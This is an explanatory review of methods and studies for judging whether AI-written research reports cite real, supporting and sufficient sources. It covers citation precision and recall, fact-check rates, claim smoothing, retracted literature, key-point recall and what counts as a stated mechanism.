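Even if every reference is real, the list may differ from one a human expert would choose. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) compared the reference lists of 10,000 published papers with references GPT-4o had suggested, without searching, from each paper's title, authors, year, venue and abstract. They kept only suggestions that matched a database of real publications, so the comparison leaves out fabricated works.

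For each list, they drew a citation graph, a network whose points are papers and whose lines are the citations between them. They also made random lists by shuffling references among papers in the same field. They then had a program classify the lists by kind using only the shape of the graph, with features such as how many connections each paper had and how often papers formed tightly linked groups. In a separate test, the program used embeddings of the references' titles and of the original paper's title and abstract. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

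| Information available | Classifier | Accuracy, human vs GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Graph structure | Random forest | 61% |
| Graph structure | Graph neural networks | 52–58% |
| Embeddings | Random forest | 83% |
| Embeddings and graph structure | Graph neural networks | 93–94% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, told human lists from random ones with 90% accuracy using structure alone. The structural features therefore contain information, but GPT-4o's lists reproduce most of it. If a classifier's errors are evenly divided between the two groups, a "human" verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 at 61% accuracy and about 13 at 93%. When the team replaced the embeddings with random numbers, accuracy fell to chance, so the improvement came from the meaning of the text.

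The classifiers learned to recognise who had chosen the references, not whether the choices were good, so a difference in meaning is not necessarily a fault. However, about 6% of GPT-4o's suggestions were clearly odd, because they were published after the paper that was supposed to cite them.

GPT-4o is an old model, and an agent that searches the web may choose quite different references. The team repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, also without search. The random forest distinguished Claude's reference lists from human ones with 54% accuracy using structure and 77% using embeddings, both lower than for GPT-4o.

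## Whether the cited source supports the claim

Once a checker knows that a source exists, the next step is to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the document into claims, usually one per sentence.
2. Work out which citations belong to each claim.
3. Fetch the text of each cited source.
4. Have a person or an LLM judge compare that text with the claim.

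A judge needs the cited sources for this check, even though fetching them is slow. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), LLM judges without access to citation records rated how verifiable medical answers were. They agreed no better than chance, and their ratings reflected how well referenced the text looked. When the judges were given a report on which papers existed and were relevant, two of the three systems they rated scored only 1.36 to 1.50 out of 5.

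### Precision and recall

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claims. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined them as follows:

precision = (F + P) / N

recall = fully supported claims / claims that need a citation

N is the number of citations, and F is the number that each support a whole claim on their own. P is the number that each support part of a claim, counted only when the claim's sources together support all of it and no single source does. Liu and colleagues treat every statement about the outside world as needing a citation, even "The Pope is Catholic".

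Here is an invented example with five claims and four sources:

| Claim | Sources cited | What they support | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Salt water freezes at a lower temperature than fresh water | A | All of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. Rock salt is cheap but corrodes steel | A, B | A supports "cheap" and B "corrodes steel" | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 3. Calcium chloride gives off heat as it dissolves | B, C | B supports all of it, C none | Yes | 1 of 2 |
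| 4. Rock salt can't melt ice at −30 °C and harms roadside trees | D | Only the harm to trees | No | 0 of 1 |
| 5. Crews sometimes spread salt before snow falls | None | Nothing | No | 0 of 0 |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. All five claims are true, so neither figure measures factual correctness.

Precision depends on the scoring rule. It rises to 5/6 (83%) if partial support always counts, and drops to 2/6 (33%) if each citation has to support the whole claim by itself, because neither source for claim 2 does.

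Liu and colleagues had people check the answers of four AI search engines in early 2023. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Those systems are long out of date. The engines whose answers annotators rated most useful tended to have the lowest precision, though four engines provide only weak evidence of a pattern. Liu and colleagues suspect that some engines copied sentences from web pages, which kept the citations accurate but made the answers less relevant.

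### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues drew on 130 research questions to test their 14 models. A program extracted the citations from each report and paired them with sentences, and each pair received three pass-or-fail scores. *Link Works* is a pass if the page loads. *Relevant Content* is a pass if an LLM judge finds that the page covers the same topic as the claim. *Fact Check* is a pass if a judge finds that the page supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates. Eight of the models show the range:

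| Model | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-source) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

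All 11 commercial models scored at least 94% for links and 80% for relevance, but only 39% to 77% on Fact Check. Newer models didn't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

These figures limit how much a working link or a relevant page can raise the chance that a source supports the claim. Even if every citation that passed Fact Check also passed the other two checks, the likelihood ratio for the commercial models would be between 1.00 and 1.13 for a working link, and between 1.14 and 1.60 for a relevant page. Under that assumption, 88% of GPT-5.4's unsupported citations still led to a relevant page, so learning that a page is relevant would raise the chance of support only from 48% to 51%.

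Fact Check measures whether the cited page supports a claim, although Onweller and colleagues describe it as a measure of factual accuracy. A claim that repeats an error from the cited page would therefore pass.

Several features of the method probably make the scores too low:

- **Missing text.** The relevance judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words. The paper doesn't state whether the Fact Check judge had the same limit. If it did, any fact further down a long page would have counted as absent.
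- **Citations assigned backward.** When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also attached it to the uncited sentences before it. Models often do use one citation for several sentences, but some of those sentences may contain the model's own reasoning.
- **One source at a time.** The program evaluated each pair separately, so two sources that support a claim only in combination could both fail.
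- **Absence as failure.** The judge gave the same score to a page that contradicted a claim, a page that didn't mention it and a case it was unsure about. This is reasonable in a test of support, but the failure rate is not the rate at which models misstate their sources.

The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. The number of questions is unclear too. Some success rates, such as 83.3%, are impossible with 130 questions per model, but all 14 rates are possible with 30. The gap between relevance and support is probably real, since it is large for every model, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

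### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, for two models. The table gives the models' Fact Check scores.

| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

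GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Claude's by 22, an average drop of 42. Link Works and Relevant Content scores stayed above 92% throughout, so neither measure would have shown the decline.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with too many sources confuses what each one contains. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate overload from other effects of a longer search. A longer search probably also changes the report, for example by adding more specific claims or longer passages between citations, and either change would make failures more likely. The paper gives no sample sizes. Claude's three scores at 50 calls could have come from as few as 49 citations, so chance may explain part of its decline, but GPT-5.4's decline is too large to attribute to chance.

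*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that agents cite pages they haven't opened, which is another possible cause of poor support. On 65 research questions, GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which could easily leave out a study's limitations.

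Singha Roy and colleagues studied *smoothing*, in which a claim has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. One report stated that a method of training AI across several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between their data. According to the sources, the method reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A check that looks for one supporting passage could miss this, because one source may support part of the claim while others limit it.

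To detect smoothing, one program searched all the cited documents for evidence that supported a claim, and another for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. On the same questions, 27% of claims scored 3 or more for GPT Sol 5.6, 29% for Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Two people also scored 73 claims. The judge matched the first person exactly on 56% of them, and the two people matched each other on 58%. But the first person agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so many of the flagged claims are open to dispute.

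The team then gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited and told them to match each claim to the strength of the evidence. The share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Providing only the full text or only the instructions helped much less. Within each system, reports that cited more documents had almost no more smoothing. These results suggest that reading more of each source helps, even when there are many sources, although smoothing is not the same as failing Fact Check.

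### Real papers that don't support the claim

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked whether 4,863 biomedical citations pointed to real papers and whether those papers supported the claims they were cited for. Three open-weight models had produced the citations while using search tools to answer unsolved research questions. Only 0.7% of the identifiers failed to resolve. An LLM judge read the title and abstract of each real paper and found that 15.9% did not support the claim. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the figure at 10.6%.

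In one case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic illness. The figure was roughly correct, and the model named the right trial in the text, but the identifier it gave belonged to a different paper in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. That paper was an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine.

The 15.9% excludes citations that only partly support the claim. The first judge found that 37.4% of the papers fully supported the claim and 46.7% partly supported it. If only full support counted, the failure rate would be 63% for the first judge and about 39% for the second.

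Reading only abstracts doesn't seem to have inflated the rate. A judge that read the full text of the papers behind 149 citations found that 16.1% did not support the claim.

The two judges agreed less with a human reader than with each other. The reader, who had no medical expertise, reviewed 50 citations from a sample that deliberately included many disputed ones, and found 6 unsupported. The first judge found 18 and the second 11. Jeong measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.29 between the reader and the first judge and 0.51 between the reader and the second. The judges had a kappa of 0.755 with each other on a larger sample, but they could share the same errors.

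Jeong suggests two explanations for the disagreement. The judges may be too strict about borderline cases, or the reader may have accepted papers on the right topic that didn't establish the specific claim. Only experts could tell which is right. The reader and both judges did agree on some blatant errors, including the vaccine citation.

Citation errors were far more common in reference answers that a language model had written for the benchmark. Nearly all of the citations' identifiers resolved, but about 74% led to papers that didn't support the claim, so Jeong didn't use those citations for grading.

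### Where the errors start

Checking a finished report's claims against their cited sources can reveal an error but not how it got there. Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors through three open-source systems of this kind.

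For each sentence without adequate support, they compared the orchestrator's text with the material it had received. They looked for four types of error:

| Error | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The material doesn't fully support the sentence |
| Reliance on uncited input | The sentence depends on material that had no citation |
| Uncited output | The material had citations, but the sentence has none |
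| Insufficient citations | The sentence leaves out some of the citations it needs |

If they found none of these, they repeated the test on the agent that had supplied the material, and continued back to the original web pages if necessary. The results for 20 research questions were:

| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
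| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

The two lowest recall figures have different causes. MS-Agent mostly lost track of where its information came from, and some of its citations pointed to its own notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that TrajectoryKit's smaller language model caused this, since the three systems have similar designs.

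The method may exaggerate the orchestrator's role. It works backward from the end of the process and stops at the first error it finds, so if a researcher and the orchestrator both made a mistake, it attributes the failure to the orchestrator. In a separate sample of each agent's work, AI-Q's researchers made mistakes in 71% of sentences and its orchestrator in 31%. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which evaluates six agents on questions chosen to provoke failures, puts more emphasis on early errors that spread through the rest of the process. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) labels every step of an agent's work by stage, such as planning or retrieval, which makes it possible to calculate an error rate for each stage.

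Four people also classified 50 sentences from AI-Q. Each sentence had two readers, and a third person settled disagreements. The automated method produced the same classification for 76% of the sentences.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple repairs on AI-Q with 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with excerpts from the web pages, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each raised recall from 64.5% by about 5 percentage points, not much more than the standard error of about 4 points. The excerpts also raised precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, a more convincing improvement.

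### Why the rates differ so much

Two other evaluations widen the range further. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, tested public search and deep research systems on 303 questions in August 2025. For each answer, they recorded which statements cited which sources (C) and which sources actually supported which statements (S). They then calculated

citation accuracy = |C ∩ S| / |C|

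citation thoroughness = |C ∩ S| / |S|

where the vertical bars mean the number of statement–source pairs. Accuracy is a form of precision. Thoroughness is the share of all available support that the answer cites, so it differs from recall, for which one sufficient source is enough.

Citation accuracy ranged from 31% for GPT-5 with web search to 79% for GPT-5 Deep Research. You.com's ARI agent listed nearly 200 sources per answer. It cited almost every source that could support a statement (97% thoroughness), but its accuracy was only 39% because it also cited many sources that didn't support the statement.

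Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's deep research agent had 58% citation accuracy, yet 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support from any listed source. Both can be true only if nearly all its accurate citations belonged to statements the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

Perplexity's agent scored highest for citation quality on the company's own benchmark, *DRACO* (2026). DRACO contains 100 tasks based on real user requests, and experts helped write the grading criteria. On average, about 5 of the 39 criteria for each task concern citations, and they mainly reward citing primary sources. Scores on these criteria ranged from 42% to 65%. Perplexity has an interest in the result, and the version it tested may be much better than the one in DeepTRACE. The two evaluations also measured different things, since a report can cite the right documents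 but attach them to the wrong claims.

| Evaluation | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Claim–citation pairs where the page supports the claim | 39–77% (commercial models) |
| Jeong | Real citations where the abstract at least partly supports the claim | 43–87% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations where the page supports the statement | 31–79% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences needing support that have it from their citations | 7–59% |
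| DRACO | Points for citing suitable sources | 42–65% |

One reason for the differences is how evaluations treat partial support. In the road-salt example, precision could be anywhere from 33% to 83% depending on that treatment. Some evaluations are strict about one measure and lenient about another. The grading instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) give zero for recall to any claim that needs a citation and lacks one, but they count a source towards precision even if it supports only some key points.

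A report can get a low citation score mainly because many of its claims have no citations. In *DREAM* (2026), an open-source agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 4.78 for citation integrity because it rarely linked claims to sources, though it scored 58.15 for factuality and 75.95 for coverage of key information. A precision score would not have counted the uncited claims, because it measures only whether the cited sources support the claims attached to them.

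The verdict also depends on the text available to the judge. Jeong's main judges read abstracts, while Hirsch and colleagues used the text the agent had retrieved. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues fetched the pages again and excluded the roughly 15% they couldn't open, whereas Onweller and colleagues counted such pages as failed links.

Judges also vary in accuracy. *EG-GRPO* (2026) reports that an LLM judge agreed with people on 91% of 67 claims when deciding whether the retrieved text contained enough evidence. In DeepTRACE, the judge's decisions about whether a source supported a claim correlated moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators across 100 cases. Changing the judge in DRACO from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.2 lowered the best system's overall score from 70.5% to 50.4%. However, the top four systems ranked in the same order under all three judges DRACO tried, so comparisons within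 one evaluation are more dependable than the percentages.

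## Whether a well-sourced document is true and complete enough

A report can mislead readers even if every citation supports its claim. Its sources may be wrong, some claims may have no source, and it may leave out something readers need.

### Accurate citations of bad sources

The Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe, was first described in 1968 as a stream of warm, dry air above a moist layer. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three AI tools 102 articles that mention the plume and asked each to write a synthesis. One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the articles contain the same mistake, so a checker that compared the sentence with one of them would have found it fully supported. It took an expert who knew the original definition to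 catch the error.

Retraction causes a similar problem. A journal retracts an article when its findings are no longer reliable, but the text usually stays available and still makes the same claims. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles in mid-2025. Ten were the most cited on record, and five were recent retractions. For each article, the researchers asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the article. They also asked whether the article had been retracted, and why.

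In the overviews and lists, Microsoft Copilot included retracted work without a warning for 2 of the 15 articles, and SciSpace did so for 8. ChatGPT 5 did best on the full set of questions, answering all five correctly for 8 articles. The three tools designed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not answer all five correctly for any article. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called an article "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong.

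A model that can't search the web is a poor check for retractions. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of these articles as not retracted. They made only 28 false claims of retraction in a comparison set of 34,070 articles. A verdict of "not retracted" is therefore only 1.1 to 1.2 times as likely for an article that hasn't been retracted as for one that has.

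Looking the article up in a database of retractions works better and costs little. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that a program can calculate from such a database:

R = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without a warning) / (citations that support claims)

Retractions are rare, so a system that cites broadly would often score about 0.998. The score also counts every source equally, however much the report depends on it. A report with 50 citations, one of them to a retracted work, scores 0.98 even if its main conclusion depends on that work.

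Some sources are weak even though they haven't been retracted. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) found that Google's and OpenAI's deep research agents cited Facebook and Reddit, and relied mostly on survey papers and summaries instead of the original research. Mistakes in a survey carry over to a report that relies on it.

Good sources can also be unrepresentative. In a separate test, Al Kalbani and colleagues had five AI tools search for the Spanish plume articles. Between them, the tools found 78% of those published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Limited access was a large part of the problem. When the researchers logged in to a university library, OpenAI's Codex found 82 of the 102 articles, up from 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79, up from 15. Some of the search reports gave wrong titles, but every article the five tools named was real, so checking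 the listed articles would not have revealed the missing ones.

### Claims without citations

A citation check has nothing to compare an uncited claim with. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, get around this by searching for new evidence. Their program splits a report into segments and extracts statements about checkable things such as numbers, dates, events and people. For each statement, an agent running on GPT-5-mini searches the web, whether or not the report gave a source. It labels the statement *right* if the evidence supports it, *wrong* if the evidence contradicts it and *unknown* if there isn't enough evidence. The score is

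ratio = right statements / all statements checked.

The team collected 100 reports from each of nine commercial systems in 2025. A separate judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the reports for quality, including coverage, insight and clarity, but not for factual accuracy. Results for six of the systems were:

| System | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
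| Manus | 58 | 82.3% | 3.9% | 13.9% | 5.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 76.6% | 4.8% | 18.6% | 8.51 |
| DeepSeek | 25 | 76.4% | 7.2% | 16.3% | 5.25 |
| OpenAI | 46 | 76.2% | 5.9% | 17.9% | 7.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 60.7% | 10.8% | 28.5% | 7.53 |
| Perplexity | 61 | 58.9% | 14.8% | 26.2% | 6.86 |

All nine systems produced more unknown statements than wrong ones. The ratio counts both the same way, so a system can lose points for true statements that are hard to look up.

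Systems often ranked differently on accuracy and quality. Manus had the highest share of correct statements but the second-lowest quality score. DeepSeek came third for accuracy and last for quality, and its reports contained fewer than half as many statements as those of most other systems. Claude had the second-lowest accuracy and the second-highest quality. The judge gave its own developer's system the top quality score, but GPT-5 also ranked that system first and gave seven of the nine systems the same rank as the judge did.

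The fact-checking agent agreed with human experts on 73% of 80 statements, with "wrong" and "unknown" counted as one category. Wang and colleagues had an expert, assisted by GPT-5.2, re-examine 20 of the disagreements. The expert sided with the agent in 70% of them, which suggests that the human labels were far from perfect. A web search can also find pages that repeat a common error, so even a "right" label doesn't guarantee that a statement is true.

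Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DEER*, take a different approach. Writers often cite a source once and then discuss it for several sentences, so DEER looks for an earlier citation that an uncited sentence depends on. It sorts claims into six types and checks three of them against the cited sources. The examples here are invented:

| Type of claim | Example | Checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own citation | Rock salt can't melt ice below about −21 °C [1]. | Yes |
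| Depends on a citation in the same section | On colder nights, crews need a different salt. | Yes |
| Depends on a citation in an earlier section | The temperature limit also matters for bridges. | Yes |
| Recaps the document | This report compared three road salts. | No |
| Needs no citation | Ice makes roads slippery. | No |
| Needs a source but has none | Half of all road crews use too much salt. | No |

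Claims of the last type most need checking, but DEER doesn't check them. Each one lowers a separate score for how much of the report has evidence, by the same amount whether the claim is true or false.

Deep research agents scored between 6.0 and 7.1 out of 10 for what Han and colleagues call information integrity, which covers source support and the quality and variety of the sources. Models without web search scored between 1.1 and 2.3, probably because their reports had few usable sources. The low scores don't show that most of these models' claims were false.

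DEER's verdicts on individual claims are also uncertain. In a test on 87 claims, people had judged 82 supported and 5 unsupported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have been right 94% of the time. The low-cost setting that Han and colleagues chose for large-scale checking was right 77% of the time, and at least 15 of its 20 errors must have been rejections of supported claims. It was right 88.5% of the time on a set with many deliberately falsified claims. Han and colleagues acknowledge that DEER evaluates how well reports match their evidence, not whether their claims are true.

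### An encyclopedia written from memory

A document can also be largely accurate without citing anything. For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. Each model started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the subjects that article linked to, and so on.

Saeed and Razniewski audited 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. A program split each article into individual claims and retrieved evidence from Wikipedia or a selected set of websites. It searched using only the subject's name, so that errors in the article could not influence the search. A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, then labeled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence. The results for GPT-5-mini's articles were:

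| Subjects | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| One link from the starting article | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Six links from the starting article | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Not in Wikipedia, checked on the web | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

All of these articles would fail a check for references, although evidence supports at least two-thirds of the claims in the random sample. If the verdicts are correct, between 68% and 99% of the claims in that sample are true, depending on how many of those with insufficient evidence are true.

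Whether a claim is classed as supported or unresolved can depend on where the checker looks. For an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported 4 of 10 claims and left 6 unresolved. Other websites supported 5 of those 6. But the model may also have invented some obscure subjects, and a checker who finds no evidence can't tell whether a subject is invented or is real but rarely written about.

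Saeed and Razniewski note that their metric does not measure "coherence, neutrality, completeness, salience, or omission". In one experiment, they told the models to write from a left-leaning, neutral or conservative perspective. The perspective changed what the articles emphasised but had little effect on how often their claims were right. For example, GPT-5-mini's articles on the Malay people asserted the same facts from all three perspectives, but the left-leaning version used 13 terms from a list of left-associated vocabulary, while the neutral version used 2.

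### Enough for a particular use

A test of semantic sufficiency has to start with the document's use, because sufficiency depends on it. DEER divides sufficiency into three parts. *Completeness* is whether the report covers everything the request requires, in enough depth. *Scope* is whether it states what it includes, leaves out and assumes. *Helpfulness* is whether the information is specific and practical enough to use.

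Han and colleagues tested five deep research agents, which scored between 4.1 and 4.7 out of 10 on these three parts combined, compared with 7.1 to 7.7 for format and style. The agents were particularly weak on scope.

For each of DEER's 50 tasks, experts also listed what an adequate report must contain. On 45 reports, LLM judges' overall scores had an average correlation of 0.64 with experts' ratings. The correlation was 0.62 when the judges were given 101 detailed criteria that applied to every topic, and adding the experts' lists raised it to 0.75. The correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.81. These figures are noisy because Han and colleagues calculated each correlation from only three reports on the same task and then averaged the results. Still, they suggest that a judge needs to know what a particular topic requires, and that a longer general checklist can't replace that knowledge.

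A more direct test is whether a reader can answer the questions that the use raises:

1. Write the questions that someone must be able to answer for this use, with answers from a trusted source.
2. Give a reader, either a person or a language model, only the document.
3. Have the reader answer each question or state that the document doesn't contain the answer.
4. Calculate the share of questions answered correctly.

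A road crew might need to know whether rock salt will work at −25 °C and how much to spread at −5 °C. If a document gives the temperature limit but no amounts, a reader can answer only the first question, so the document scores 50% on these two questions. Yu and Wang used this kind of test to compare records by Claude Opus and Claude Haiku, and found a large difference between records that had all passed the linter.

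A reader that is a language model may already know the answers, so asking it the same questions without the document shows how much the document adds. The result also depends on who writes the questions, because questions drawn from the document itself can't reveal what it leaves out.

### Key-point recall

*Key-point recall* is the share of the main points in a human-written reference document that also appear in the generated one. Bao, Nayeem and colleagues (2025), in *SurveyGen*, had a language model extract the key points from a published survey, then used question answering to test whether each point was present in a generated survey on the same topic. With *n* key points, H₁ to Hₙ, and a generated document G, the score is

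KPR = (1/n) × Σ present(Hᵢ, G),

where present(Hᵢ, G) is 1 if the point appears in G and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a guide to road salt has five key points: why salt melts ice, the temperature below which rock salt stops working, the damage salt does to steel, the heat that calcium chloride gives off, and how much salt to spread. A generated document that covers the first four has a key-point recall of 4/5, or 80%. A road crew using it still wouldn't know how much salt to spread, but the score doesn't reflect how serious that omission is because the measure weights all five points equally.

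Bao and colleagues tested models on 120 highly cited surveys in biology, medicine, psychology and computer science. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, wrote surveys with four different levels of help:

| Material given to the model | Key-point recall |
|---|---|
| Only the topic | 46.6% |
| Papers with abstracts similar to the topic | 42.2% |
| Papers chosen for relevance, impact and diversity | 50.3% |
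| The human authors' references and outline | 54.7% |

The model's recall was lower when it was given real papers from a simple search than when it worked from memory. Better papers helped, but even with the human authors' references and outline, the model missed almost half of the key points, partly because it saw only the papers' abstracts, which leave out most of their content.

Key-point recall assumes that the human-written survey is correct, up to date and suited to the reader's purpose. A generated survey gets no credit for including an important finding published after the human-written survey, and it loses points for leaving out something that later research has disproved. False or irrelevant additions don't lower its score. Bao and colleagues make a similar criticism of citation recall, the share of the human-written survey's references that a generated survey also cites. A generated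 survey that cited 8 of 10 human-selected references and more than 20 irrelevant ones would have 80% recall but less than 29% precision.

A published answer key may also be available to the system being tested. *TaxoBench* (2026) compares the papers that deep research agents retrieve with those cited in expert-written surveys. In 504 runs, the agents retrieved the survey that served as the answer key 119 times. One agent, Qwen, accounted for 77 of these. An agent that finds the survey can copy its references without searching the field, and its recall would then show little about how well it would find papers on a topic that nobody has surveyed.

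### Three reviews of the same 102 articles

The Spanish plume study lets us compare citation counts with expert opinion. A published human review had already sorted the 102 articles into 18 that discussed the plume substantially and 84 that mentioned it in passing. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Claude Code, Codex and Google's NotebookLM all 102 articles, but not the review, and asked each for a synthesis on ten themes. Two experts who didn't know which tool had written which synthesis rated each theme from 1 to 5 for writing, depth, accuracy, insight and usefulness. Reviewer A had led the human review, and Reviewer B had not worked on it.

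| | Claude Code | NotebookLM | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,480 | 3,624 | 3,919 |
| Articles cited | 79 | 41 | 27 |
| Substantial articles cited (of 18) | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| Substantial articles expected by chance | 13.9 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Mean rating, Reviewer A | 4.32 | 3.68 | 3.34 |
| Mean rating, Reviewer B | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.92 |

The tool that cited the most articles also cited the largest number of substantial ones, so the citation count was a reasonable sign of coverage in this narrow sense. But it is a poor sign of how well a tool selected articles. The fourth row gives the number of substantial articles each tool would have cited, on average, if it had picked the same number of articles at random. Claude Code cited all 18 substantial articles, largely because it cited most of the collection, and this was about 1.3 times its random average. Codex missed five substantial articles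 but cited 2.7 times its random average.

A tool can also cite an article without using it well. When the tools sorted the 102 articles in a separate task, all three identified the 18 substantial ones but also classified 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. In the syntheses, all three overstated how much the literature agrees, despite instructions not to claim a consensus without evidence. Both reviewers rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight. The instructions may have contributed to this gap, because they penalised unsupported statements but didn't call for interpretation.

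Reviewer A ranked the syntheses in order of citation count, while Reviewer B ranked Codex first, though it cited the fewest articles. Reviewer B's mean ratings were only 0.14 points apart, so that ranking is close to a tie. The two reviewers gave the same rating only 24% of the time, and Reviewer A's ratings were 0.94 points higher on average.

Three documents are too few to establish whether citation count predicts quality. Three documents can be ranked in only six ways, so a count unrelated to quality would still match a reviewer's ranking one time in six. Claude Code's synthesis was also about twice as long as the others, and Reviewer A may have preferred it for its detail rather than its citations. Each tool wrote only one synthesis, on one topic, so a second run might have produced a different order.

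## How a check for a stated mechanism works

A check for a stated mechanism looks for a passage that explains why something happens. In the road-salt guide, for example, one of the five key points was why salt melts ice. The check can search for a word such as "because", score technical detail, require evidence or look for a particular mechanism by name.

### What a mechanism is

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting point to an end point. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the other cell and change its electrical charge. Each stage leads to the next through a specific activity. If nobody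 can name the activity that connects two stages, the explanation is incomplete. Saying that one stage "causes" the next isn't enough, because "cause" doesn't specify whether one thing pushes, dries or burns another.

Many true statements therefore do not describe a mechanism. "Salted roads have less ice" reports a correlation, "salt is a de-icing agent" applies a label, and "salt clears roads by getting rid of the ice" restates the result. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also excludes general laws, so under its standard "dissolved substances lower the freezing point of water" is not a mechanism, even though it gives correct predictions.

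An explanation can also describe a mechanism and be wrong. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that DNA has holes of different shapes, and that the building blocks of a protein line up by fitting into them. James Watson moved the holes to RNA, a related molecule, to match newer evidence. The proposed parts and activity could have lined up the building blocks, but later evidence disproved the idea. Machamer and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make something intelligible whether or not it is correct. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives an example that has steps but relies on a substance that doesn't exist, "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen". It also gives a true explanation that has no steps, "the cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms".

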